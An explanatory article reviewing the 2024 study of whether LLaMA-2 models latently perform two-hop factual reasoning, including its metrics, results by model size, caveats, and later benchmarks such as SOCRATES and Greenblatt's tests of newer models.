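# Sohee Yang on scaling and latent two-hop reasoning: why the first hop improved and the second did not

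## What the 2024 paper asked and how it measured each hop

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Training stores many facts in the network's numerical weights, called parameters, and a model can often complete "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" with "Lula". Some prompts, called two-hop prompts, need two such facts. "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" doesn't include Stevie Wonder's name, so a person would go from the song to the singer and then from the singer to his mother. The unnamed entity that links the two facts, here Stevie Wonder, is the bridge entity. The phrase that refers to it, "the singer of 'Superstition'", is its descriptive mention. The first hop is working out the bridge entity from the descriptive mention, and the second is using the stored facts about that entity to complete the prompt.

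A model can write these steps out. If it first writes that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition", it can then use his name from the text. Intermediate steps written before the answer are called a chain of thought. Latent reasoning happens inside the network, without written intermediate steps, and is much harder to observe. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for latent reasoning in three models of different sizes and found that the larger ones were better at the first hop but no better at the second. Sohee Yang and Sebastian Riedel worked at Google DeepMind and University College London (UCL), Elena Gribovskaya and Nora Kassner at Google DeepMind, and Mor Geva at Google Research and Tel Aviv University. They published the paper at the August 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Bangkok.

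Yang and colleagues asked whether a model combines two stored facts internally or has simply stored the combined answer. Checking whether its completion is correct does not settle this. If "Superstition" and "Lula" appeared close together in the training text, the model may have learned that pairing directly, a shortcut that bypasses Stevie Wonder. And a model that has the wrong name for Stevie Wonder's mother could carry out both hops and still get the answer wrong. Yang and colleagues also expected several pathways to contribute to a model's output at once, some of them as shallow as matching words that often occur together. So they looked for signs that a two-hop pathway was active, even where another pathway had more influence on the final answer.

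One reason to care about latent two-hop reasoning is parameter efficiency. Suppose, for illustration, that a singer has 100 songs and people might ask about the mother, father, spouse, birth city and birth country of each song's singer. A model that can compose facts needs 105 facts, 100 linking the songs to the singer and five about the singer. A model that stores every combined answer needs 500 entries, and the gap widens with each new relation.

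The other reason concerns model editing, which means changing a fact inside a trained model without retraining it. Suppose an editor changes the stored name of a company's chief executive. The model's answer about the chief executive's birthplace should change too, but it will only if the model infers the birthplace from the new name rather than recalling the old answer as a separate fact. Earlier researchers had already found that edits to single facts tend not to spread to the facts that depend on them. Yang and colleagues thought that editing only the base facts could never correct a model that recalls complex facts whole, but that evidence of a latent two-hop pathway would give later work something to strengthen.

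### The prompts and the models

Testing this needs many two-hop prompts, each with a matching prompt that names the bridge entity. The authors built a dataset of them, TwoHopFact, from Wikidata, a public database that records facts as triplets such as (Superstition, singer, Stevie Wonder). Joining that triplet to (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula) yields one item. The dataset has 45,595 such pairs of facts in 52 types, and "mother of song's singer" is one of the types. A few others show the range:

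| Type | Two-hop prompt | Bridge entity | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth city of novel's author | The author of the novel Ubik was born in the city of | Philip K. Dick | Chicago |
| Stock exchange of video game's developer | The developer of the game 'Strider' is listed on a stock exchange named | the company Capcom | Tokyo Stock Exchange |
| President of capital's country | The country with Warsaw as its capital is led by president | Poland | Andrzej Duda |

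The authors wrote one template by hand for each relation and filled it twice, once with the descriptive mention and once with the bridge entity's name. For example, the two-hop prompt "The author of the novel Ubik was born in the city of" has the one-hop partner "Philip K. Dick was born in the city of", with the same correct answer. Since the two prompts differ only in how they refer to the bridge entity, the model's output for the one-hop prompt can show what the model would answer if it had the name.

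Both facts in a pair should have one clear answer, so the authors chose relations with a single object, or with one object far better known than the rest, and favored well-known entities. For facts that change, such as who runs a company, they used the answer as of January 1, 2022, to suit the models' training period. The largest type, on the country where a game's developer has its headquarters, has 3,761 prompts (about 8% of the total), and the smallest, on the spouses of chief executives, has 31.

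The authors tested three LLaMA-2 models, released by Meta in 2023, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They did no further training, so any two-hop pathway they found would have come from ordinary pretraining.

### The first hop: does the bridge entity come to mind?

"Come to mind" needs a definition that a computer can evaluate. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (32 in the 7B model, 40 in the 13B and 80 in the 70B). Each layer adds to every token's vector, partly by drawing on the tokens before it. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix with one column for every token in its vocabulary and converts the results into probabilities for the next token.

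The logit lens applies that final conversion early. Researchers take a hidden state from a middle layer and convert it as if it came from the last layer. This ranks every token in the vocabulary by its logit, the raw score a token has before scores are turned into probabilities. The method works reasonably well because each layer adds to a running vector instead of replacing it, so vectors in the middle layers tend to encode information in roughly the same way as those at the end.

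Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to define the entity recall score:

$$\text{EntRec}_l(e_2, \tau) = \log \text{softmax}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(x_l)\,W_U\big)_{\text{index}(e_2^{(0)})}$$

Here $\tau$ is the prompt, $e_2$ is the bridge entity and $e_2^{(0)}$ is the first token of its name. The vector $x_l$ is the hidden state after layer $l$ at the last token of the descriptive mention. LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before converting its final hidden state into token scores, $W_U$ is the vocabulary matrix used for that conversion, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The recall score is the log probability of a token such as "Stevie", computed from the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'". A higher score means stronger recall. For example, a probability of 1% gives a score of about −4.6, and 0.1% gives about −6.9.

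The choice of position matters because a token cannot draw on later tokens, so the last token of the descriptive mention is the first place where the network has the whole description. Earlier studies had also found that models tend to gather information about a subject at its last token. The next word in the prompt is "is", not "Stevie", so the prompt gives the model no particular reason to favor the name there.

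Some names are common enough to score fairly well after any phrase, so Yang and her coauthors compared each prompt with an altered version whose description no longer points to the bridge entity. In entity substitution, they swapped the first entity for another of the same kind, so that "the singer of 'Superstition'" became "the singer of 'Thriller'". In relation substitution, they kept the song and changed the relation, which gave "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". They drew the replacement entity at random from prompts of the same type, and the replacement relation from a short handwritten list. The first hop counts as a success at a given layer if the score for Stevie Wonder is higher with the original prompt than with the altered one.

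If the description had no bearing on the recall of Stevie Wonder, the original prompt would score higher about half the time, so chance is 0.5. Yang and colleagues computed the share of successes separately for each layer. A tiny rise in the score counts as much as a large one.

The two substitutions rule out different explanations for a success. Entity substitution keeps the words "the singer of" in both prompts, so a general tendency to recall singers after those words cannot explain a success, but a mere association between the title "Superstition" and Stevie Wonder still could. Relation substitution rules out that association by keeping the title in both prompts, but it allows the first explanation again, since "the singer of" may favor singers' names in a way that "a plagiarist of" does not. Some of the replacement relations are also odd, such as "the country which banned singing" a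 given anthem, and odd phrasing could itself lower the score. Success on both tests is better evidence than success on one, although a model that merely added the two associations together could pass both.

### The second hop: does stronger recall change the answer?

Recalling Stevie Wonder is of no use for this prompt unless something later in the network acts on it. If the second hop takes place, then stronger recall of Stevie Wonder should push the model's completion of the two-hop prompt toward its completion of "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". To measure how close the two completions are, the authors defined a consistency score:

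$$\text{CnstScore}(\tau_{2H}, \tau_{1H}) = -\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_{2H}, p_{1H}) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_{1H}, p_{2H})$$

The symbols $p_{2H}$ and $p_{1H}$ stand for the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary after the two-hop and the one-hop prompt, and $H(Q,P) = -\sum_i P_i \log Q_i$ is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts draws from another. Swapping the two sets changes its value, so the authors averaged both directions. The minus signs make a higher score mean closer agreement.

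Accuracy, the more obvious measure, can miss a second hop that a model has performed. If a model has the wrong name for Stevie Wonder's mother and gives that same name for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", it may well have performed the second hop, but a test of accuracy would record a failure. Wrong one-hop answers were common, and all three models completed the one-hop prompt correctly for only 17,231 of the 45,595 items, or 38%. Accuracy also depends on which answers the researchers accept, and it cannot register a small shift in the probabilities. Yang and colleagues also considered the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences, which are standard measures of the difference between two distributions. They rejected both because each contains an entropy term, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, which can obscure the signal they wanted.

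Recall and consistency might go together across prompts simply because famous singers are easy on both counts. To test whether higher recall causes higher consistency, Yang et al. needed to raise recall within one prompt and measure the change in consistency. They could do this by changing the hidden state $x_l$, because the model computes both scores from it, though neither score is a function of the other.

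They ran the two-hop prompt and took the hidden state at the end of the descriptive mention. They then computed the gradient of the entity recall score with respect to that hidden state, which is the direction in which a small change raises recall fastest, and moved the hidden state along it:

$$\hat{x}_l(\alpha) = x_l + \alpha \nabla_{x_l}\text{EntRec}(x_l)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the nudge. The altered hidden state replaces the original, and the remaining layers run as usual to produce new output probabilities at the end of the prompt. The consistency score is therefore a function of $\alpha$, and its derivative at $\alpha = 0$ shows whether consistency starts to rise or fall as recall increases. A positive derivative counts as a success for the second hop at that layer, and a negative one as a failure.

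By the chain rule, this derivative equals the dot product of two gradients, one of recall and one of consistency. The test therefore checks whether the direction that strengthens "Stevie" and the direction that brings the two completions together point broadly the same way. Two unrelated directions would have a positive dot product about half the time, so chance is again 0.5. The test cannot cover the last layer, because a change there at the descriptive mention has no later layer to carry it to the end of the prompt.

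A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose that the vocabulary has three tokens, "Lula", "Mary" and "Anna". The one-hop prompt, which names Stevie Wonder, gives them probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The two-hop prompt gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The cross-entropies in the two directions are about 0.89 and 1.12, their average is 1.00, and the consistency score is −1.00. Now nudge the hidden state toward stronger recall of "Stevie", and suppose that the two-hop probabilities move to (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). The cross-entropies fall to about 0.82 and 0.96 and the score rises to −0.89, which counts as a success. Had the nudge moved the probabilities to (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) instead, the score would have dropped to −1.14, a failure. (The real test uses the slope at the starting point and not a step as large as this one.)

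In the same example, a perfect match, where the two-hop prompt also gave (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), would score −0.80 rather than zero. A more lopsided set such as (0.8, 0.13, 0.07) would score higher, at −0.74. The score rises with agreement, but to some degree it also rises with confidence in the token that the one-hop prompt already favors.

To measure the two hops together, Yang et al. counted how often a prompt passed both tests at the same layer. The chance level for this joint measure is 0.25, assuming that each test has a 50% chance of being passed at random, independently of the other.

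### Two checks on the scores

Both scores are proxies for something that can't be observed directly, and Yang and colleagues tested each separately. To test the entity recall score, they compared it with the model's tendency to name the bridge entity. The score is taken at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'", where a writer could add a comma and the name as an appositive: "the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder". If the score tracks recall of the bridge entity, it should be related to how likely the model is to generate that appositive. Yang and colleagues concluded that the score is a reasonable proxy, but described the evidence as indirect. It is indirect because the logit lens already reads a hidden state as a prediction about coming tokens, so the score is, by construction, close to a measure of the model's tendency to write the name next. Only the second-hop test addresses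 whether the rest of the network can use that recall.

Yang and coauthors checked the consistency score by comparing three situations with prompts in the style of a chain of thought, always measuring consistency with the one-hop prompt. In the first, the model got only the two-hop prompt. In the second, the text first stated that the singer of "Superstition" is Stevie Wonder, so the model had the bridge entity but still had to supply his mother's name from its own knowledge. In the third, the text also stated the mother's name, so the model could copy it. If the score captures the use of the model's own knowledge, it should be highest in the second case, where the model has the bridge entity but not the answer.

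The results came out in that order. Consistency was lowest for the bare two-hop prompts, and its average was higher for prompts that gave only the bridge entity than for those that also gave the answer. The low score of the bare prompts is not very informative, since any text that mentions Stevie Wonder is bound to resemble the one-hop prompt more closely. The comparison between the two kinds of hint is more informative, because a score that only measured how easy it was to produce the right answer would have been highest for the prompts that included it.

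## The results by model size, and how the authors read them

The larger LLaMA-2 models passed the first-hop test on more prompts than the smaller ones, but they did not pass the second-hop test more often. For each test, Yang and colleagues compared the models by the highest share of prompts that passed at any one layer. The table gives these peaks, with the layer in parentheses. Layers are numbered from zero, so the last layer is 31 in the 7B model, 39 in the 13B and 79 in the 70B.

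| Test | Chance | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, entity substitution | 0.50 | 0.71 (31) | 0.72 (39) | 0.78 (79) |
| First hop, relation substitution | 0.50 | 0.63 (20) | 0.64 (36) | 0.76 (75) |
| Second hop | 0.50 | 0.64 (30) | 0.65 (14) | 0.61 (40) |
| Both hops, entity substitution | 0.25 | 0.46 (30) | 0.43 (35) | 0.45 (73) |
| Both hops, relation substitution | 0.25 | 0.38 (30) | 0.37 (35) | 0.43 (74) |

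Nearly all of the first-hop improvement came between 13B and 70B. The step from 7B to 13B added only 0.01 under either substitution. The second hop stayed above chance at every size but didn't get stronger. In the 7B model, the middle and late layers scored above 0.5 by a statistically significant margin. A 7B model with random, untrained weights stayed near 0.5, as expected if 0.5 is the right baseline.

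The results for both hops together are flat under entity substitution but rise from 0.38 to 0.43 under relation substitution. The authors took this rise as a sign that larger models may do somewhat better there. It probably comes from the first hop, which rose by 0.12 under relation substitution between 13B and 70B while the second hop fell by 0.04. The authors also noted that in the later layers of the 7B model, more than 80% of prompts passed at least one of the two tests, which is not far above the 75% expected by chance.

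### Differences between types of fact

The overall figures depend heavily on a few subjects. About 27% of the prompts describe the author of a novel and 23% the developer of a video game, so half the dataset is about books and games. Yang and colleagues therefore also counted how many of the 52 types of fact gave strong results in each model:

| Test | Peak needed to count as strong | 7B | 13B | 70B |
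|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, entity substitution | 0.80 | 18 | 25 | 34 |
| First hop, relation substitution | 0.80 | 21 | 27 | 38 |
| Second hop | 0.80 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Both hops, entity substitution | 0.64 | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Both hops, relation substitution | 0.64 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The contrast between the hops is sharper in these counts than in the averages. With each increase in model size, more types had a strong first hop and fewer had a strong second hop. Eleven types had a strong first hop in all three models under both substitutions. In one of them, the prompt identifies a country by its anthem and the model has to name its president, as in "The country with the national anthem 'Azat u ankakh Artsakh' is led by president". This type's first-hop peaks under entity substitution were 0.97, 0.92 and 1.00. It was also one of only two types with a strong second hop in every model (0.84,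 0.89 and 0.82). In the other, the model has to name the founder of the university that a person attended as an undergraduate.

The authors set the threshold for both hops together at 0.64, which is 0.8 squared, the share of prompts that would pass two independent tests if each had a pass rate of 80%. A type can therefore count as strong even if more than a third of its prompts fail at least one test. The paper's introduction says that up to 23% of types (12 of 52) show latent two-hop reasoning in more than 80% of cases, but that figure counts types using the 64% threshold. The type with prompts such as "The national anthem of the country with Zagreb as its capital is named" cleared 0.64 in every model under both substitutions. It reached 0.82 in the 13B model, but only 0.66 and 0.68 in the 70B model.

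Some types are also very small. The one about presidents and anthems has 38 prompts, so a single prompt moves its score by almost three percentage points. Taking the best layer also tends to raise scores in small types, especially for the 70B model, which has 80 layers against the 7B's 32. This could explain part of the growth in strong first-hop types, but not the drop in strong second-hop types, since the 70B model had the same advantage there and still had the fewest.

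### What the authors concluded

Yang and colleagues reported substantial evidence for the first hop and moderate evidence for the second hop and for both together. They concluded that a latent two-hop pathway exists but that its use depends heavily on the type of prompt. They wrote that the second hop's lack of improvement with model size might indicate a fundamental limitation of current architectures or of pretraining. In their closing discussion, they described "potential limitations" in the current approach to scaling and noted that the evidence came from one family of models.

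They suggested that a remedy might come from the choice of pretraining data, from loss functions (the quantities that training tries to minimize) that encourage a model to retrieve and use its knowledge, or from architectures with a stronger built-in tendency to represent knowledge internally. They tested none of these. They also left open that ordinary pretraining might be enough, and suggested studying how the types with strong results came to work so well. Newer models, such as those discussed in the LessWrong post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, have since made a fixed ceiling less plausible.

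The authors also offered their result as a possible explanation of the compositionality gap, which is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those where it can answer both single-hop questions. If a model knows both facts for 100 questions and answers 60 of the two-hop versions correctly, its gap is 40%. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Ofir Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. They found that as models grew, single-hop answers improved faster than two-hop answers, so the gap did not shrink. A second hop that fails to improve with size could produce this pattern, because a larger model would know more single facts without being better at combining them.

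The explanation is plausible, but the two findings concern different things. The gap is about final answers, which a model can also get right through shortcuts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) later introduced a test designed to avoid this problem. The second-hop test is about a small change inside the network, and a model can pass it on a prompt it answers wrongly.

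Later results also conflict on whether the gap persists as models grow. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), GPT-2 models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters answered 93% or 94% of single-hop questions correctly after training on such questions, but only 1% of two-hop questions at every size. Even the largest of these models, though, has only about a ninth as many parameters as the smallest LLaMA-2.

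Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found that the gap was smaller in larger models. It fell from 72% to 39% between the 1B and 405B versions of Llama 3, and from 74% to 49% between the 1B and 32B versions of OLMo 2, another openly available family. The gains shrank as the models grew, and the 405B Llama did no better than the 70B. Only two of the four tasks in this comparison chained facts about the world, such as going from a park to its country and then to the capital. The other two were translating a word's antonym into Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. They also gave the models ten worked examples in a bare question-and-answer format, where Press and colleagues had used full questions. Given these differences, their result does not overturn the earlier one for GPT-3, but it does show that the gap does not stay the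 same at every size in all language models.

### The authors' caveats

Yang and colleagues thought their numbers might be a lower bound on how much latent two-hop reasoning the models do. They tested only one pathway, in which recalling the bridge entity at the end of the descriptive mention affects the completion. A model may retrieve the same information in other ways. They also required both hops to appear at the same layer, although the effect of the first hop could pass to other layers before the second begins. For example, if a model identifies Stevie Wonder at layer 20 and looks up his mother at layer 35, testing each layer separately could miss the connection.

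The measurements also have limits. Wikidata contains errors, and it is hard to ensure that each fact has only one good answer. The entity recall score uses only the first token of a name, so it cannot distinguish Stevie Wonder from another Stevie. It also relies on the logit lens. The authors acknowledged that this method can be biased and brittle, and that models may encode information differently in different layers. They argued that these flaws matter most to researchers who want accurate predictions from early layers, whereas they wanted to study the model's internal workings as they are.

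That reply works better for the late layers than for the early ones. If an early layer encodes Stevie Wonder in a form that the logit lens cannot read, the recall score will not reflect it, regardless of the study's purpose. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, found such cases with a different method of reading hidden states. So the recall score may not peak at the layer where the model works out the bridge entity.

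### A check using the correct answer

The flat second hop could have been a product of the consistency score, which compares two sets of probabilities and ignores whether either is right. In an appendix to the paper, Yang and colleagues reran the test with the log probability of the correct answer in its place. A prompt now passed if stronger recall of Stevie Wonder made "Lula" more likely. They used the 17,231 prompts whose one-hop versions all three models had completed correctly:

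| Second-hop measure, same 17,231 prompts | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency score | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Log probability of the correct answer | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The new measure gave slightly lower values but the same pattern across model sizes, with peaks at almost the same layers, so the choice of score is unlikely to explain the result.

In a second check, the authors tested whether missing knowledge could be hiding an improvement in the second hop, since a model that does not know the name of Stevie Wonder's mother has little to use there. They compared prompts whose one-hop versions all three models completed correctly with prompts whose one-hop versions all three got wrong, sampling 9,734 of each so that both groups had the same mix of fact types. The second-hop peaks were 0.62, 0.65 and 0.62 for the first group and 0.65, 0.65 and 0.61 for the second. Scale made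 no clear difference in either group.

The similarity of the two groups fits the authors' view that a model can carry out the second hop with a wrong fact. It also fits a less favorable reading, in which strengthening "Stevie" might make the model favor completions that suit any well-known singer, without drawing on anything specific about his mother. The result for the correct answer counts against that reading, though the rise in the probability of "Lula" could be part of a general rise for first names. Comparing "Lula" with the names of other singers' mothers would help distinguish the two explanations.

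### Problems with comparing the two hops

The published numbers raise several further problems that Yang and colleagues did not discuss. The most important is that the second-hop test counts how often consistency goes up, not by how much. In an invented example, a small model has a slope of +0.1 for 64 prompts in 100 and −0.1 for the other 36, while a large model has a slope of +1.0 for 61 prompts and −0.1 for 39. The large model makes far more use of the bridge entity on average, yet gets the lower score. Counting signs makes sense because the size of a slope depends on the scale of a model's hidden states and is hard to compare between models. Still, a flat count does not show that the second hop is no stronger in larger models.

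Even a very good second hop could score poorly. If the two-hop completion already matched the one-hop completion, stronger recall could not bring them closer, and the sign of the slope would depend only on whether the nudge made the model more confident in the tokens it already favored. The 7B model was far from this point, since its consistency was much lower for bare two-hop prompts than for prompts that named the bridge entity. The authors reported that comparison only for the 7B model, so we cannot tell from it whether the 70B model came closer on some types of prompt.

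The first-hop peaks under entity substitution have a different weakness: all three fall in the last layer, where a hidden state affects only the prediction of the next token, not the rest of the prompt. The rise from 0.71 to 0.78 therefore shows that larger models are more inclined to write "Stevie" straight after "the singer of 'Superstition'", not that they have more recall available for the second hop. The peaks under relation substitution are better evidence, because they fall at layers 20, 36 and 75, from which information can still reach the end of the prompt. They also show the larger rise, from 0.63 to 0.76, so the evidence for first-hop improvement does not come from the last layer alone. In the 70B model, however, only four layers come after the peak, which leaves little room for a second hop that starts there.

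The joint results are weaker evidence of a connected pathway than the comparison with 0.25 suggests. Each test on its own has a pass rate above 0.5, so the joint rate would exceed 0.25 even if the two hops had nothing to do with each other. Multiplying the separate peaks gives a rough idea of what unrelated hops would produce:

| Both hops | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity substitution, product of peaks | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
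| Entity substitution, observed | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Relation substitution, product of peaks | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Relation substitution, observed | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

The observed rates are close to the products. If some prompts triggered a full two-hop pathway and others did not, the same prompts should tend to pass both tests, and the joint rate should be higher than the product. The comparison is rough because the peaks come from different layers. At any single layer, the true product cannot be higher than the one in the table and is probably lower, so the comparison could miss a modest link between the hops. Publishing both pass rates at the layer of the joint peak would show whether there is one.

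If the 45,595 prompts were independent, each figure would have a standard error of about 0.002, and the fall in the second hop from 0.64 to 0.61 would be too large to be sampling error. But the prompts come from only 52 types and share templates, so they carry less information, and a different choice of relations might have changed the result. The authors also ran the 70B model at half precision and the two smaller models at full precision. Coarser rounding could flip the sign of slopes close to zero and so pull the 70B result toward 0.5. This effect is probably small, but so is the fall, at about 1,400 prompts. It is safer to treat the second hop as flat across these three models than as getting worse.

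## Tests of whether larger and newer models answer correctly

A more direct way to study latent reasoning is to ask two-hop questions, prevent the model from writing out steps, and check its answers. A correct answer shows that the model combined the two hops, as long as it had no shortcut, but a wrong answer doesn't show which hop failed. A model that wrongly names the mother of the singer of "Superstition" may not have recalled Stevie Wonder, or may have recalled him but not his mother. These tests can't establish that the second hop is the weak one, but they show whether the whole process improves, and researchers have run them on far more models than the three versions of LLaMA-2.

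### Results from late 2026

Even very large models often fail to combine two facts that they know. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models, with reasoning switched off, on questions built from Wikidata, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" A question counted only if the model could supply each of its facts separately. From memory, the models got 37% to 64% of two-hop questions right, and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. When the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and among 16 decoy chains, every model got all the two-hop questions right. So these models can follow a two-step chain, but they do it much less reliably when they have to recall the facts from their own parameters.

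The scores from memory may still be too high. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly links entities that are not neighbors in the chain, but two items can appear together in a text without such a link. For example, a page about *Jaws* that says Steven Spielberg was born in 1946 mentions both the film and the year.

Smaller models can fail at two-hop questions even when the prompt contains all the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, stated for each of three other people which of the first three was born in the same year, and asked when one of these other people was born. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. The perfect two-hop scores in *ImplicitHop* suggest that more scale or further training can overcome this, though the models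 and questions differ too much to say which. Larger models also fail some two-hop tasks. When Detkov and colleagues gave models a random network as a list of links and asked for a point exactly two links from a starting point, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron succeeded only 9% to 40% of the time. Twelve other models, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern.

The largest recent jump came with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had models solve competition mathematics problems without a chain of thought. AISI estimated each model's time horizon, which is the time humans need for problems that the model solves half the time. The horizon was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautioned that contamination, the presence of test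 problems in the training data, may have inflated the estimate. Mathematics also requires much more than looking up two facts, so this is only indirect evidence about two-hop recall.

Astra handles longer chains of facts than Sol, at least on a few handwritten prompts. In one prompt, the models had to identify the inventor that Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his last name and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra was right in all 20 runs and Sol in 30%. When the prompt described Belgrade only as the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube, Astra was right 70% of the time and Sol was never right. When it also described the Danube as the longest river through Albert Einstein's birth city, Astra's accuracy fell to 20%.

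### SOCRATES: a test designed to exclude shortcuts

The follow-up that Yang and colleagues released in 2024 controls for shortcuts more strictly than any of these tests. Their dataset, SOCRATES, has 7,232 questions of 17 types, written as unfinished sentences for the model to complete. In one type, the model has to name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a given person was born. The given person is the first entity, the year is the bridge entity and the laureate is the answer.

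Yang and colleagues first chose facts that are each well known but rarely appear together in texts. They also dropped questions whose first entity and answer have some other direct connection. Their example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, but Johansson was also born there, so a model could get it right without recalling 1984.

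This left about 100,000 candidates. Most developers don't publish their training data, so Yang and her coauthors instead searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora. They removed every question whose first entity and answer appeared in the same document, under any of their known names. They also checked with Google searches, and the strong results for certain question types remained.

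To catch guesses, Yang and colleagues also removed the identifying details from the prompt, for example by replacing Scarlett Johansson's name with "the person". If a model still gave the right answer, they excluded the question for that model. They told chat models to fill in the blank without reasoning first, and threw out correct responses that listed several candidates or included the intermediate step, as in "1984, United States".

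The resulting score is latent composability:

$$\text{latent composability} = \frac{\text{two-hop questions answered correctly}}{\text{two-hop questions whose two single facts the model knows}}$$

Both counts leave out the excluded questions. Apart from these exclusions, the score is the compositionality gap subtracted from 100%.

The authors tested 41 models from nine families, including open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters. The two best performers were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o:

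| Bridge entity | Questions in SOCRATES | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

GPT-4o reached 92.8% with a chain of thought, so impossible or badly worded questions do not explain its 7.6% without one. Writing out the bridge entity was enough to fix most failures, and models almost never missed a question with written steps that they had answered correctly without them.

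The overall score reflects the dataset's mix of questions more than latent reasoning in general. The bridge is a year in 96% of the questions, mainly because the document search removed so many of the others. On a set with equal numbers of country and year questions, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%. The authors speculated that country questions are easier because pretraining texts more often present facts about countries together or already combined. Another possible reason is that a university's name often reveals its country, which would make the first hop very easy, although the authors tried to remove the obvious cases.

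They also used a method called Patchscopes to look inside one model, Mistral 7B. They copied the hidden state at the end of the descriptive mention into a different prompt and checked whether the model then produced the bridge entity's name. It produced the name more often for countries than for years. This suggests that many of the year questions fail at the first hop, even though that was the hop that improved with model size in the LLaMA-2 study.

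#### How much shortcuts matter

To test the effect of the filtering, Yang and colleagues built a second dataset with nearly the same mix of question types but no protection against shortcuts. Average latent composability was about three times as high on this dataset, and every model they compared scored higher on it. They also checked the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues had used to measure the compositionality gap. For 85% of these questions, the first entity and the answer appeared together in at least one document in Dolma, a public training corpus. A correct answer to such a question is therefore weak evidence of composition, although one shared document doesn't prove that a model memorized the pairing.

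OLMo 7B allowed a stricter check, because its developers published all its training data in order. The authors tested 557 saved versions of the model from successive points in pretraining. For 110 two-hop questions, OLMo knew both single facts at some point and was probably not guessing. It answered 13 of these questions correctly at some point, and in 12 of the 13 it learned the single facts before it began to answer the two-hop question. The first entity and the answer had not appeared together in any training sequence. Ordinary pretraining can therefore produce real latent composition in a fairly small model, though only occasionally.

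#### From no improvement to marginal improvement

Yang and colleagues compared model sizes using only questions for which all the compared models knew both facts. GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points (118 questions), and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4 points (31 questions). Larger Mistral and Qwen 2.5 models also did better than smaller ones. The researchers called the improvement marginal and concluded that adding parameters alone is not an effective way to improve latent reasoning. The gains were much larger with a chain of thought. The 6.7-point gain is small in absolute terms but large relative to GPT-4o's overall score of 7.6%.

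Yang's earlier paper found that the second hop did not improve with model size, while the follow-up found that the whole process improved slightly. Both can be true, because a correct answer needs both hops and a better first hop alone can raise the score. For example, if a small model completes the first hop on 60% of questions and the second on 10% of those, it answers 6% correctly. A larger model that completes the first hop on 80%, with the same success rate on the second, would answer 8% correctly. SOCRATES can't show whether the gains came about this way.

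### Greenblatt's test of newer models

In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research reported much higher scores for newer models. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of his two-hop questions and 34% of his three-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

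Greenblatt's questions start from a number, such as an element's atomic number or someone's age at death, and use it to look up something else. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Longer questions add more lookups, such as a three-hop question that asks for the motto of the state that was Nth to join the union, where N is the atomic number of selenium. He chose question forms with so many possible answers that always giving the most likely one would score below 5%. He used facts that models learn in pretraining because models are much worse at composing synthetic facts taught by later training, as Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) reported in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*.

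The scores aren't directly comparable with those from SOCRATES. Greenblatt paired unrelated facts to prevent shortcuts, rather than searching training documents. He also scored every question, whether or not the model knew the single facts. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, so missing knowledge explains few of its failures, but it may explain some of GPT-4's. Even so, numbers and years link the facts in most of his questions, and year bridges were the type that GPT-4o failed on in SOCRATES.

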